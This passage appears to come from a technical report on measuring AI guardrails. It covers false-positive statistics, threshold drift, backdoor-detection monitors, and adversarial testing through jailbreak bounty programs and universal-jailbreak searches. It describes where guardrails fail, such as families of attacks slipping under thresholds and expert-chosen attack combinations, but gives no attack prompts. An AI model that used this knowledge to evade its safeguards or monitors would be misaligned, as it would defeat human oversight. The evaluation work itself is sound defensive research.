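| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.2% | 80.5% | 48.3% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.6% | 87.3% | 31.0% | 78.6% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 40.4% | 55.3% | 65.7% | 76.3% |

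Iris leads in every column, but its lead over DeepSeek on requests shrinks from 32 points to about one when the false-alarm limit doubles from 5% to 10%. DeepSeek's own verdicts flag 8.6% of safe requests, and because its scores bunch near 0 and 1, a threshold strict enough to meet the 5% limit misses many real violations. The gap at 5% is therefore weak evidence that Iris is better at telling harmful requests from safe ones.

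The table shows the reasoning models at their highest reasoning effort, but some did better at the limit when they reasoned less. Qwen3.8-27B caught 70.6% of harmful requests at low effort, which cuts Iris's lead over its best rival from about 12 points to 8. Choosing thresholds on the same items used for scoring could have inflated every model's score, but when Ovalle and colleagues chose them on separate items, no score changed by more than 1.2 points.

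A false-positive limit of 5% is still far too loose for many live systems, and this test has too few safe requests to compare models well at stricter limits. At 0.1%, a threshold could flag only one of the 1,716 safe requests, so the comparison would depend on each model's one or two worst mistakes.

### Whose labels?

The test also favoured Iris. Iris's developers wrote the policy, built the test around it and trained the guard on it, whereas most of the other guards received the policy in a prompt, and Qwen3Guard used its own policy.

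Removing items with disputed labels reversed the ranking of Shieldstral and Iris on the public benchmarks. With the original labels, Shieldstral had a higher average F1 than Iris on both requests (0.819 to 0.816) and responses (0.853 to 0.820). Ovalle and colleagues then had DeepSeek and GLM judge every item by the Iris policy, and dropped the 16% where both models disagreed with the original label. On the remaining items, Iris had the higher average F1 on both requests (0.941 to 0.874) and responses (0.933 to 0.904). Almost nine in ten of the dropped items had been labelled "harmful".

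An operator who uses the Iris policy should trust the filtered ranking more than the unfiltered one, but an operator with a different policy has little reason to trust either. The filter inflates the scores of DeepSeek and GLM because it removes exactly the items that both would have classified differently from the label. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge this and also report the unfiltered scores.

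People and models disagree about labels even when they apply the same policy. Ovalle and colleagues labelled their training data with a panel of language models. The panel's labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. Some of the mismatches will be human errors, and some will be borderline items with no right answer.

Disagreement on that scale matters little when an evaluator compares detection rates of 79% and 47%, but it can make a small false-positive rate impossible to measure. Suppose 1% of the items labelled benign are really violations and the guardrail catches 90% of those. Its measured false-positive rate will be about 0.9% even if it never flags a harmless item. Evaluators can correct for this by rechecking every flagged item that was labelled benign, which takes little work when flags are few. To correct the detection rate, they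 have to recheck the misses and a sample of the catches.

Using another guardrail's verdicts as labels doesn't solve the problem, because a new guardrail would be marked wrong whenever it corrected one of the old one's mistakes. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail for agents, warns against mistaking agreement with the current policy for ground truth.

### How many items are enough?

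A rate measured on a test set is an estimate, and a binomial interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result. Unit 42 found one false positive in 1,000 prompts for Platform 1 and six for Platform 2. The 95% intervals run from 0.003% to 0.56% for Platform 1 and from 0.22% to 1.3% for Platform 2. They overlap, and the difference could be chance. Platform 3's interval, from 11% to 15%, is well above both.

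Categories within a benchmark are often much smaller. Iris caught 96 of 157 requests about chemical weapons and the best rival caught 103, a gap of seven. The interval for Iris's catch rate runs from 53% to 68%. Because both guards judged the same requests, the better test uses only those on which their verdicts differed. If they differed on more than about ten, a gap of seven isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

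When a test finds no errors at all, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent items is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so larger rates are implausible. Some consequences:

- HERALD flagged nothing in MT-Bench with three of its four models. MT-Bench has 80 questions, so the true rate on such questions could still be almost 4%.
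- A guardrail that flags none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts could have a rate of 1.2% on prompts of that kind.
- Iris caught all 75 harmful responses about fraud, which is compatible with missing 4% of them.
- Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, tested a guardrail on 29 labelled cases. Even a perfect score on 29 cases would leave room for an error rate of about 10%, and more for violations and benign items taken separately.

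To support a claim that the false-positive rate is at most 0.1%, an evaluator needs to test 2,995 benign items with no false positives. Each false positive raises the number of items needed.

| False positives found | Benign items needed to support "at most 0.1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |
| 17 | about 25,500 |

These are minimums, and a good guardrail can easily fail the smallest test. If its true false-positive rate is 0.05%, half of what the claim allows, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false positives on 2,995 items. Giving it a 90% chance of passing takes about 25,500 items, with up to 17 false positives allowed.

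All of this assumes independent items, and benchmark items are often variants of each other. Suppose 3,000 benign prompts are really 100 originals, each in 30 wordings. If the guardrail treats all wordings of a prompt alike, the test contains only 100 pieces of evidence, and the upper limit after a perfect score is 3% instead of 0.1%. In less extreme cases, the effective number of items is about

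n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of variants per original and r is the correlation between the guardrail's verdicts on variants of the same original. With m = 30 and r = 0.2, the 3,000 prompts are worth about 440. Language models can multiply test items almost for free, so a headline count says little by itself. POLY-GUARD has over 100,000 items, but they come from about 1,000 rules, or roughly a hundred for each.

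Adding items to a benchmark narrows the confidence interval around the rate measured on it, but doesn't reduce the difference between the benchmark and real use. For example, a million exam questions would let us estimate the false-positive rate precisely, but only for exam questions.

### A better test

These problems point to three separate test sets, each with its own result.

| Set | Where the items come from | What to report |
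|---|---|---|
| Natural benign | A random sample of the operator's own traffic, or the nearest available substitute | False-positive rate with its interval, after people recheck every flag |
| Hard benign | Harmless items that resemble violations, several for each type of confusion | False-positive rate for each type |
| Violations | Several independent sources for each type of harm | Detection rate for each type and source, at the threshold chosen on natural benign items |

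The evaluator should split the data by source and by family (an original item and all its variants), so that no family appears in both training and test. Training should exclude all data from at least one source of violations and one source of benign items. The evaluator should choose the threshold on one part of the natural set and measure the false-positive rate on another. Attacks written to defeat the guardrail belong in a separate adversarial test, because their success rate depends on how hard the attackers tried.

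The natural set and the violation set need very different sizes. Supporting a claimed false-positive rate of 0.1% takes thousands of natural items, but most need close reading only if the guardrail flags them, because a small proportion of unflagged violations would hardly change the result. For violations, variety matters more than volume. If the guardrail catches 80 of 100 independent examples of one type of harm, the confidence interval for its catch rate runs from 71% to 87%, which is narrow enough to expose a serious weakness. Intervals for both rates should come from resampling whole families of related items, so that thirty wordings of one question don't count as thirty questions.

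## What experiments show about moving a threshold to new traffic

Operators usually have to choose a threshold before they see live traffic, so they set it using a sample of benign items. A small sample makes the threshold imprecise, and collecting a larger one doesn't help if live traffic scores differently from the sample.

### How precise is a threshold?

With 200 benign items and a 1% false-positive budget, two items may score above the threshold, so the threshold is the third-highest score. Another 200 items from the same source would have a different third-highest score, so the guardrail would have a different false-positive rate.

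A binomial calculation gives the size of this effect. Suppose the operator lets k of m benign items exceed the threshold. The true false-positive rate is above x only if at most k of the sampled items came from the top share x of all benign items, so

chance that the true rate exceeds x = chance of at most k successes in m tries, each with probability x

For m = 200 and k = 2, the true rate exceeds the 1% budget 68% of the time and is more than double the budget 24% of the time. Larger samples narrow the range:

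| Benign items | Items above the threshold | True false-positive rate in 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.3–3.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.55–1.8% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.65–1.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8–1.2% |

With only 200 scores, even using the highest one as the threshold leaves a 13% chance that the true rate is above 1%. The operator needs 299 items to get that chance below 5%.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a more general guarantee. With confidence 1 − δ, the true rate is at most the budget plus √(ln(2/δ) / 2m), where m is the number of items. For 200 items and 95% confidence, the added margin is 9.6 percentage points, so a 1% budget guarantees only that the true rate is at most 10.6%. The margin is this wide because the guarantee covers every possible budget at once. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 18,400 items.

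These calculations all assume that live traffic resembles the sample.

### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested that assumption in November 2026. They ran five jailbreak detectors on four open chat models. Four of the detectors use a model's internal signals, and the fifth, a simpler one, uses perplexity, a measure of how unusual the text is. They set each threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then counted false positives on 500 benign prompts written by real users, from ToxicChat.

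| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Only HiddenDetect on Mistral stayed within the budget. On WildChat, the other set of real conversations, 19 of the 20 pairs of detector and model also went over 5%.

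Chance explains little of this. With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could produce a measured rate of up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates in the table are higher. MTK thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat also gave fewer false positives than the one set on Dolly. The more likely reason is that Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts, which puts the threshold too low. MTK and the probe were also built with Dolly prompts among their benign examples, so Dolly was easier for them than any other data.

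Resetting the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also lowered detection rates. On Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate over twelve families of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, and the probe's fell from 95.4% to 70.5%. With real users, no threshold gives MTK both the 96.5% detection rate and the 5% false-positive rate that an operator would expect from the results on curated prompts.

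### High AUROC, almost no detection

Results also varied widely between families around the 57% average. The SAA family had an AUROC of 0.942 on Llama-2 and 0.918 on Llama-3, but at the reset threshold MTK caught 11.4% of SAA on Llama-2 and 0.2% on Llama-3.

A guardrail can have a high AUROC on a family of attacks and still miss all of them at a given threshold. If every attack in the family scores higher than exactly 94% of benign prompts, the AUROC is 0.94. A threshold that 5% of benign prompts exceed would be just above the attacks' scores and catch none of them, while a threshold that 7% exceed would catch them all. The Llama-2 result is close to this example. Detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% when the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

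The problem also occurs beyond SAA and MTK. With the perplexity detector excluded, 11 of the 16 pairs had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate under 20%. Nine still did without SAA. On Mistral, MTK caught all of SAA but only 10.8% and 12.4% of two other families, although both had AUROCs near 0.93.

At a 1% budget, none of the four internal detectors averaged more than 41.6% detection on any model. The detector-model pair with the highest average AUROC, 0.962, caught 17.4%.

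Tehabsim and colleagues also tried to fix the SAA gap by changing the examples MTK compares prompts with. They replaced 200 of its 800 malicious examples with ones resembling SAA, then reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who patches one gap this way has to re-test every other type of violation.

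The study has limits, most of which Tehabsim and colleagues acknowledge. ToxicChat and WildChat only stand in for a given operator's traffic, and software rather than people labelled the benign WildChat prompts. Some of the detectors are adaptations, so the results don't rank the original methods. The attacks were published prompts that nobody had tuned to evade these detectors. Of 40 answers that an automated judge had called harmful, only three met a stricter standard when people checked them, so catching an attack doesn't necessarily mean preventing harm.

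The 1% results are less reliable than the 5% results because 1% of 500 test prompts is only five prompts. Measured rates at the 1% budget ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%, or two to ten prompts. The chat models are also small and old by current standards. These limitations don't cast much doubt on the main result, since false-positive rates of 20% or more on 500 prompts are far too high for sampling error to explain.

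### When a new threshold is enough

Resetting the threshold works when violations still score higher than benign items and only the baseline has moved. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Its monitor checks for backdoors, hidden behaviours trained into a model and activated by a trigger. It relies on a common way to speed up text generation, in which a small draft model proposes the next words and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor is triggered, the large model usually rejects far more of the draft.

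On harmless queries, the average acceptance rate ranged from about 68% for summaries to 83% for maths problems, so a threshold chosen on maths could flag ordinary summaries. The monitor still separated triggered from harmless queries within each kind of work, with AUROCs of 1.000 for maths, 0.979 for chat, 0.965 for code and 0.874 for summaries. Wen and colleagues conclude that operators should keep the detector and refresh its threshold on recent traffic. They show that the baseline moves but don't count the false alarms an old threshold would cause. If an operator can tell summaries from maths, a separate threshold for each would probably work better than a single threshold for both.

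A text-similarity guardrail did much worse. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested DonkeyRail, which flags an email agent's reply if it copies too much from earlier emails, in order to stop malicious instructions that spread by getting agents to repeat them. Xiao set the threshold on 192 legitimate replies, allowing at most three false alarms, and got none. On new replies with different request templates and email formats, the guardrail flagged 15 of 192 (7.8%) when one model wrote the replies and 69 of 192 (35.9%) when another did.

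Raising the threshold also reduced the number of replies DonkeyRail caught, from 11 to 1 of the 19 that passed the instructions on. Another reset would not help, because the scores hardly separate those replies from legitimate ones (AUROC 0.64). Nearly all false alarms at the default threshold came from replies that quoted an email or reused a template, as the user had asked. The guardrail has no input that describes what the user permitted. Quoting and template tasks made up half of Xiao's legitimate replies, so the false-positive rates don't carry over to ordinary email, but the missing information would be a problem whatever the share of such tasks.

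Xiao also found a simpler mistake in this guardrail's published results. The developers' code estimated error rates for all 21 versions by interpolating between points on a curve instead of counting flags at the threshold. For one version, the published false-positive rate was 50.0%, but a direct count gave 1.5%.

The reasoning guard that Na tested gives scores that are almost all zero or one, so a new threshold wouldn't help it. Averaging the scores from several runs probably wouldn't spread them out much, since Na found that re-running the guard's reasoning changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text.

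### Causes of threshold drift

Threshold drift is a change in a fixed threshold's error rates. Its causes look alike from outside but need different fixes. The table also includes changes in the base rate, because operators easily mistake them for drift.

| What changes | What happens | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Users or their tasks | Benign scores move | A new threshold from recent benign traffic |
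| Kinds of violation | Detection changes, false-positive rate doesn't | Newly labelled violations, often retraining |
| Base rate | Precision changes, but detection and false-positive rates don't | A new estimate of the base rate, and a new threshold if the costs call for one |
| Policy | Some items change sides | New labels, then a new threshold or retraining |
| Protected model | Scores move if the guardrail reads activations or answers | A new threshold from stored benign prompts, and a new test of detection |
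| Guardrail model | All scores change | A new threshold and a new test of detection |

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, compared changes in the base rate (the mix of items) with changes in policy (what the items mean). They studied systems that act only when confident and pass everything else on, and they required at least 90% of the actions to be correct. In one test, the system sorted customer requests by purpose. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of traffic, only 75.3% of its actions were correct with the old threshold.

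Priye and colleagues fixed this without new labels by reweighting the old labelled data to match the new mix. The figure rose to 93.5%, though the system then acted on only 45.5% of requests. The method required knowing the new mix exactly, and when they had to estimate it, the figure was 86.7%, below the target.

They then kept the requests the same and changed which actions counted as correct. Reweighting can't correct for this, because the inputs look the same as before. At a severity of 5%, fresh labels brought the figure back to 91.3%, with the system acting on about half of requests. At 10%, the procedure found no threshold it could certify. A change in safety policy has the same structure, because the requests stay the same while some of the right answers change, though the experiment didn't test a safety policy.

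**Policy and input format.** In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on agent records and custom policies that many of them had not been trained on. Every public guard had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one of these tests. Retraining a small guard on 1,000 cases, each rewritten as a prompt, an answer, a conversation and agent records, raised its average F1 by 45 points on the unfamiliar tests. Its F1 on ordinary prompts and answers fell by only 0.35 points. The comparison used the guards' default verdicts, so a new threshold alone might have produced part of the gain. Changing the threshold takes less work than retraining, so it would be the better first step for a guard that had mostly stopped flagging anything.

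Changing the protected model changes a probe's scores, because the probe reads that model's activations, but doesn't affect a filter that reads only prompts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* measured the effect on probes in 18 comparisons, replacing the model while keeping the probes and their thresholds fixed. The target false-positive rate was 1%. The measured rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and at least halved in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

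AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in these cases. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking, and so AUROC, stays the same, but more benign prompts score above the threshold. There were two groups of nine comparisons, and eight of the ten large rises were in the first group. The groups differed both in the kind of update and in how the model received the prompt, so we can't tell from this study which difference mattered.

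*When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) shows why an operator can't carry a threshold over to a new guardrail model. The paper's models decide when an assistant should interrupt a conversation with a hint, which isn't a safety task, but the thresholding is the same. Across six models, the threshold that gave a 2% false-alarm rate ranged from 0.205 to 0.725. One model's F1 fell by 28 points when it ran at another model's threshold.

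Even a settings change can break a guard. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens per verdict. The models used the tokens for reasoning and returned no valid score in 100 attempts. Software that records an empty reply as a default score would hide this failure, so operators should also count replies without a verdict.

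### Checking after a planned change

Planned changes are the easiest to check because the operator can test them before release. This requires a stored set of benign prompts, which the operator runs through the new system to count how many score above the old threshold.

*Operating-Point Failure* tested a variant that estimates the new false-positive rate from the average and spread of the stored prompts' scores. It caught 91.8% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 89.8% of the others. A rule based on changes in AUROC caught 1.9%. A general test for any change in the score distribution caught more of these cases than the estimate did, but cleared only 54.3% of the others. That test reacts to changes anywhere in the distribution, most of which don't affect which prompts get flagged.

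If the rate has changed, the operator uses the same stored prompts to reset the threshold. In the first group of comparisons, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target, without any new labels.

The stored set has to be free of harmful prompts. At a 1% budget with 1,000 prompts, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores. In the study, replacing 1% of the set with high-scoring harmful prompts raised the threshold above nearly every score, and the probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

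These benign prompts can't reveal a loss of detection. In one experiment, a deliberately tampered update lowered detection of one category of harm in three of five runs. Testing with labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed the drop, but the estimate and the AUROC rule did not. A test with about 60 labelled violations can detect a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 60% nine times in ten, with a 1% chance of a false alert. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 900.

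### Watching for unplanned drift

Users change without notice, so the operator also has to watch live traffic. The easiest signal to measure is the flag rate, which is close to the false-positive rate when violations are rare. This table shows roughly how many items it takes to detect a change, again nine times in ten and with a 1% chance of a false alert at each check.

| Change in flag rate | Normal rate 1% | Normal rate 0.1% | Normal rate 0.05% |
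|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 2,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Halves | 4,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Rises by half | 6,500 | 65,000 | 130,000 |

For example, if the guardrail normally flags 1% of items, the operator would check the count after every 2,000 items and investigate if it was 32 or more. With one check a day, that produces about three false alerts a year. A service with ten million requests a day and a 0.05% flag rate could detect a doubling of that rate within six minutes. A service with the same flag rate but only a thousand requests a day would need 40 days, and might do better to score a stored set of recent prompts every week.

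These figures assume that items are independent. In real traffic, one user may send fifty similar requests, which makes false alerts more common. Leong found that a drift detector raised 5.4 times as many false alarms on mixed traffic as its settings implied, until those settings were based on representative traffic. To get such settings, *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) suggests estimating the normal rate during an initial period without drift, then replaying traffic through the detector and adjusting its limits until false alerts are rare enough.

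How fast a detector reacts depends mostly on how large the change is. Leong's detector compared the last 100 scores with the first 100 and raised the alarm after about 40 items on average, but most of the test changes were very abrupt, replacing benign prompts with mainly harmful ones. Priye and colleagues tested a much subtler change, altering which answers were correct at a severity of 2.5%. Their monitor detected it within 2,000 spot checks only 11.3% of the time, even though it received labels for some items.

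### Finding the cause and resetting

A higher flag rate can mean that the scores of benign traffic have moved or that violations have become more common. Reading 100 of the new flags usually shows which. If most are benign, the threshold needs resetting. If most are violations, the guardrail is working, and raising the threshold would be a mistake.

That is why an operator shouldn't let software reset the threshold to flag the highest-scoring 1% of all traffic. If violations grew to 2% of traffic, such a threshold would miss at least half of them, however good the guardrail was.

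It is safer to reset the threshold on benign items only, and reviewers need to read only the highest-scoring items to do it. Suppose the operator samples 10,000 recent items and has a 1% false-alarm budget. Reviewers start from the highest score and work down, setting violations aside, until they have found about 100 benign items. The score of the next benign item becomes the new threshold. If 1 item in 1,000 is a violation, they read about 110 of the 10,000 items.

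A changed policy takes more work, because the operator needs labels to show that the guardrail's decisions are right under the new rules. Priye and colleagues calculated how many labels this takes. If 95% of automatic decisions are in fact correct, an operator needs 179 labelled decisions for an 80% chance of certifying that at least 90% are correct. Certifying fifty categories at once takes 450 labelled decisions per category, or 13,407 per category if only 91% of decisions are correct.

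Even after real drift, resetting the threshold to meet the old budget isn't always the best choice. In a million prompts containing 100 violations, MTK's old threshold on Llama-2 would catch about 40 more violations than the reset one but raise about 182,000 more false alarms. Keeping the old threshold makes sense only if a miss is more than about 4,600 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who can accept neither threshold would have to retrain or replace the guardrail.

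## What adversarial testing shows

Some changes in traffic are reactions to the guardrail. After a block, a person can reword the request, keep trying, or look for a method that worked for someone else. An evaluator therefore has to find out both how often the guardrail fails in ordinary use and how hard it is for a determined person to make it fail.

Adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to make the guardrail fail, measures how much effort an attacker needs to get through, such as hours, queries or dollars. A naturalistic test set, which evaluators sample from real use or from data close to it, measures a rate, such as the share of violations the guardrail catches. A guardrail can catch 99% of the violations that ordinary users send and still fail within an hour against an expert.

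### A miss rate on attacks is not a rate in use

Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreaks (inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards) for *Constitutional Classifiers*. Of these, 86% worked against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, compared with 4.4% when classifiers guarded the model.

The 4.4% miss rate depends on the mix of prompts Anthropic chose, which included many of the most effective known attacks and others aimed specifically at classifiers. Most people who want something harmful probably ask for it directly, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different. The 4.4% also understates the risk from a determined attacker, who can try repeatedly. If each try were a random draw from the 10,000 prompts, fifty tries would include at least one success 89% of the time, and an attacker who knew which 440 prompts worked could use only those.

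Anthropic has also published two different 95% figures from this test. In 2025 it reported that the guarded model refused over 95% of the attempts, including the 14% that the model blocked by itself. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers blocked 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Both figures are right, but only the second measures what the guardrail adds to the model's own refusals.

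A fixed attack set also becomes less informative over time, because developers train on its attacks and attackers abandon methods that stop working. After a year, a guardrail may block nearly everything in the old set while attackers get through as easily as before. Adaptive testing, in which testers change their attacks based on how the guardrail responds, has broken defences that had passed static tests.

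### Two human tests of the 2025 classifiers

Anthropic also paid people to attack the 2025 classifiers. In the first test, 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype for a reward of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

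The second test was a public demo of an updated version, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four methods universal and another borderline. The demo therefore produced one, two or four serious failures, depending on how strict the criterion is.

The two results are compatible with equally strong systems, so they don't show that Anthropic weakened the system to make it practical. Experienced participants spent about 3,700 hours on the demo and found one clearly universal jailbreak. At that rate, 3,000 hours of testing would turn up no clearly universal jailbreak about 44% of the time.

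Anthropic points out two ways the demo was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it would normally fix weaknesses as they appeared. The demo was harder in another respect, because real attackers aren't limited to a week.

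### Four systems and 21 serious failures

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues put four systems through a similar bounty program. Testers again looked for one method, this time to get a guarded model to answer all eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models wrote a grading checklist for each question, based on what a model without safeguards would answer. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as many points as the unguarded model's.

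Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it succeeds on at least six of the eight questions. The table counts these as serious failures and adds 95% intervals, calculated as if queries were independent.

| System | Queries | Serious failures | Failures per million queries | Refused in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10–32) | 0.073% |
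| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1.1–32) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (2.9–21) | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe as first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1–28) | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest failure rate, but the counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the exchange classifier were no better than the separate classifiers, it would still do at least this well by chance about one time in four (a one-sided p of 0.25). For the final system, the same calculation gives a p of about 0.15. According to Anthropic's summary, the exchange classifier cut successful attacks by more than half, but the data are consistent with anything from one-twentieth as many failures as the separate classifiers had to twice as many.

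The evidence is somewhat stronger when the three newer systems are pooled. Together they had eight serious failures in 993,000 queries, and comparing that rate with the first system's gives a p-value of about 0.045. This is moderate evidence that the newer designs, as a group, are harder to break, but it doesn't rank them. It also deserves some suspicion, because the comparison was chosen after seeing the results.

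More testing would help. If testers had sent the final system 695,000 queries and it had kept failing at the same rate, they would have found three or four serious failures. Comparing that with the first system's 13 would give a p-value between 0.01 and 0.025.

All these calculations are also too optimistic, because queries aren't independent. Testers sent the final system about 114 queries an hour, so many were probably scripted or small variations on each other. One good idea can produce several successful attacks, so the 13 failures might come from only a few separate weaknesses.

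### Effort, money and skill

The discovery rate per query depends on how testers work. A script that sends ten variants where a person would have sent one can cut the rate to a tenth, even if the guardrail hasn't changed.

Time to failure avoids that problem but has others. Four attacks got the first system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own estimates. One attack did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The final system's only serious failure took 30 hours, and Cunningham and colleagues note that every other system's fastest failure took less time. But if a system has 13 failures, the fastest will usually take less time than another system's only failure, even if both systems are equally hard to break.

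Times to failure also leave out the testers who never broke the system. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one who succeeded spent 30 of those hours. An operator needs to know both how long the successful attacker took and how much testing it took to produce that success.

Cunningham and colleagues changed the bounty program between the second and third systems. They raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions with their checklists, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that worked on every question. Most of these changes should have made testers more effective, so the table may understate the improvement, but the new questions could have made the task harder or easier. The systems also guarded different Claude models, which Cunningham and colleagues think made little difference.

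The attacker's skill can matter more than any of this. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models from four companies. They first combined known attack components at random, then had experts choose the combinations. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas.

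| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

With the same components and models, experts' choices raised the success rate about twelvefold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. A comparison of two guardrails therefore means little if a stronger team tested one of them.

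Bounty testers sent the two-stage cascade 569,000 queries without finding a method that worked on all eight questions. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. They report no universal jailbreak for the final system, but that result comes from the same kind of bounty program, with about a third as many queries, so it is weak evidence about what experts could do. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks even in "the best defended systems", according to its list of publications.

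AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares how long AISI's own experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They took 10 minutes on the first and over seven hours on the second. This is a large improvement, and the same kind of tester measured both systems, but there is only one measurement per system. By the time of the report, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

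Hours of expert time don't measure automated effort, which attackers can buy. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the computation an attack uses instead of the number of queries, because two attacks with the same number of queries can use vastly different amounts of computation. Within a single model, the computation needed to get a harmful answer varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm, so one overall figure would hide the category that is easiest to attack.

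Counting failures also gives them all equal weight. In mid-2026, Anthropic proposed a draft severity scale for jailbreaks of its cybersecurity safeguards. It scores how much more attackers can do with a jailbreak than with their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. A jailbreak that only helps attackers find flaws that ordinary scanners already detect gets the lowest rating, however reliably it works.

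### What the classifiers cost ordinary users

A guardrail that refused everything would withstand any red team (a group paid to attack a system), so a report of adversarial results should include the false-positive rate measured at the same threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems, and of the cascade's second stage, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In production, the four systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of queries.

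These thresholds erred in users' favor, unlike those of the jailbreak detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues moved from curated prompts to real users. WildChat was a closer match to real traffic than curated prompts are, and it presumably contains a larger share of suspicious requests than Anthropic's traffic does.

The final system's rate of 0.050%, measured over a month of shadow deployment, is about 39% worse than the cascade's 0.036%, but the system needs only about an eighth of the computation. Different traffic could explain some of the gap, since the two figures come from different periods.

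Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 2025 system's 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things. The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, though the summary calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The 0.38% is an increase in refusals. According to Anthropic's 2025 announcement, it was not statistically significant, so the true increase could have been zero, which makes the 87% drop hard to interpret.

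Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, but they give no figure. A chemist's false-positive rate could be many times 0.05%.

The two halves of the evaluation together still do not measure the detection rate for violations in ordinary use, because bounty testers are not a sample of the people who misuse Claude.

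### When a test finds nothing

The rule of three applies to attacks as well as to benign items. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations, so the true share for combinations drawn the same way is probably below 0.3%, much lower than Grok's 6.3%. But an attacker needs only one that works, and if a toolkit can produce ten million different attacks, 0.3% of them is 30,000.

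FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak would cost an attacker $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for either of the models in which FAR.AI found none. The $14,000 figure is a lower bound that depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. Ten times as many unsuccessful trials would raise it roughly tenfold without any change to the models. FAR.AI calls the result "not a certificate of safety".

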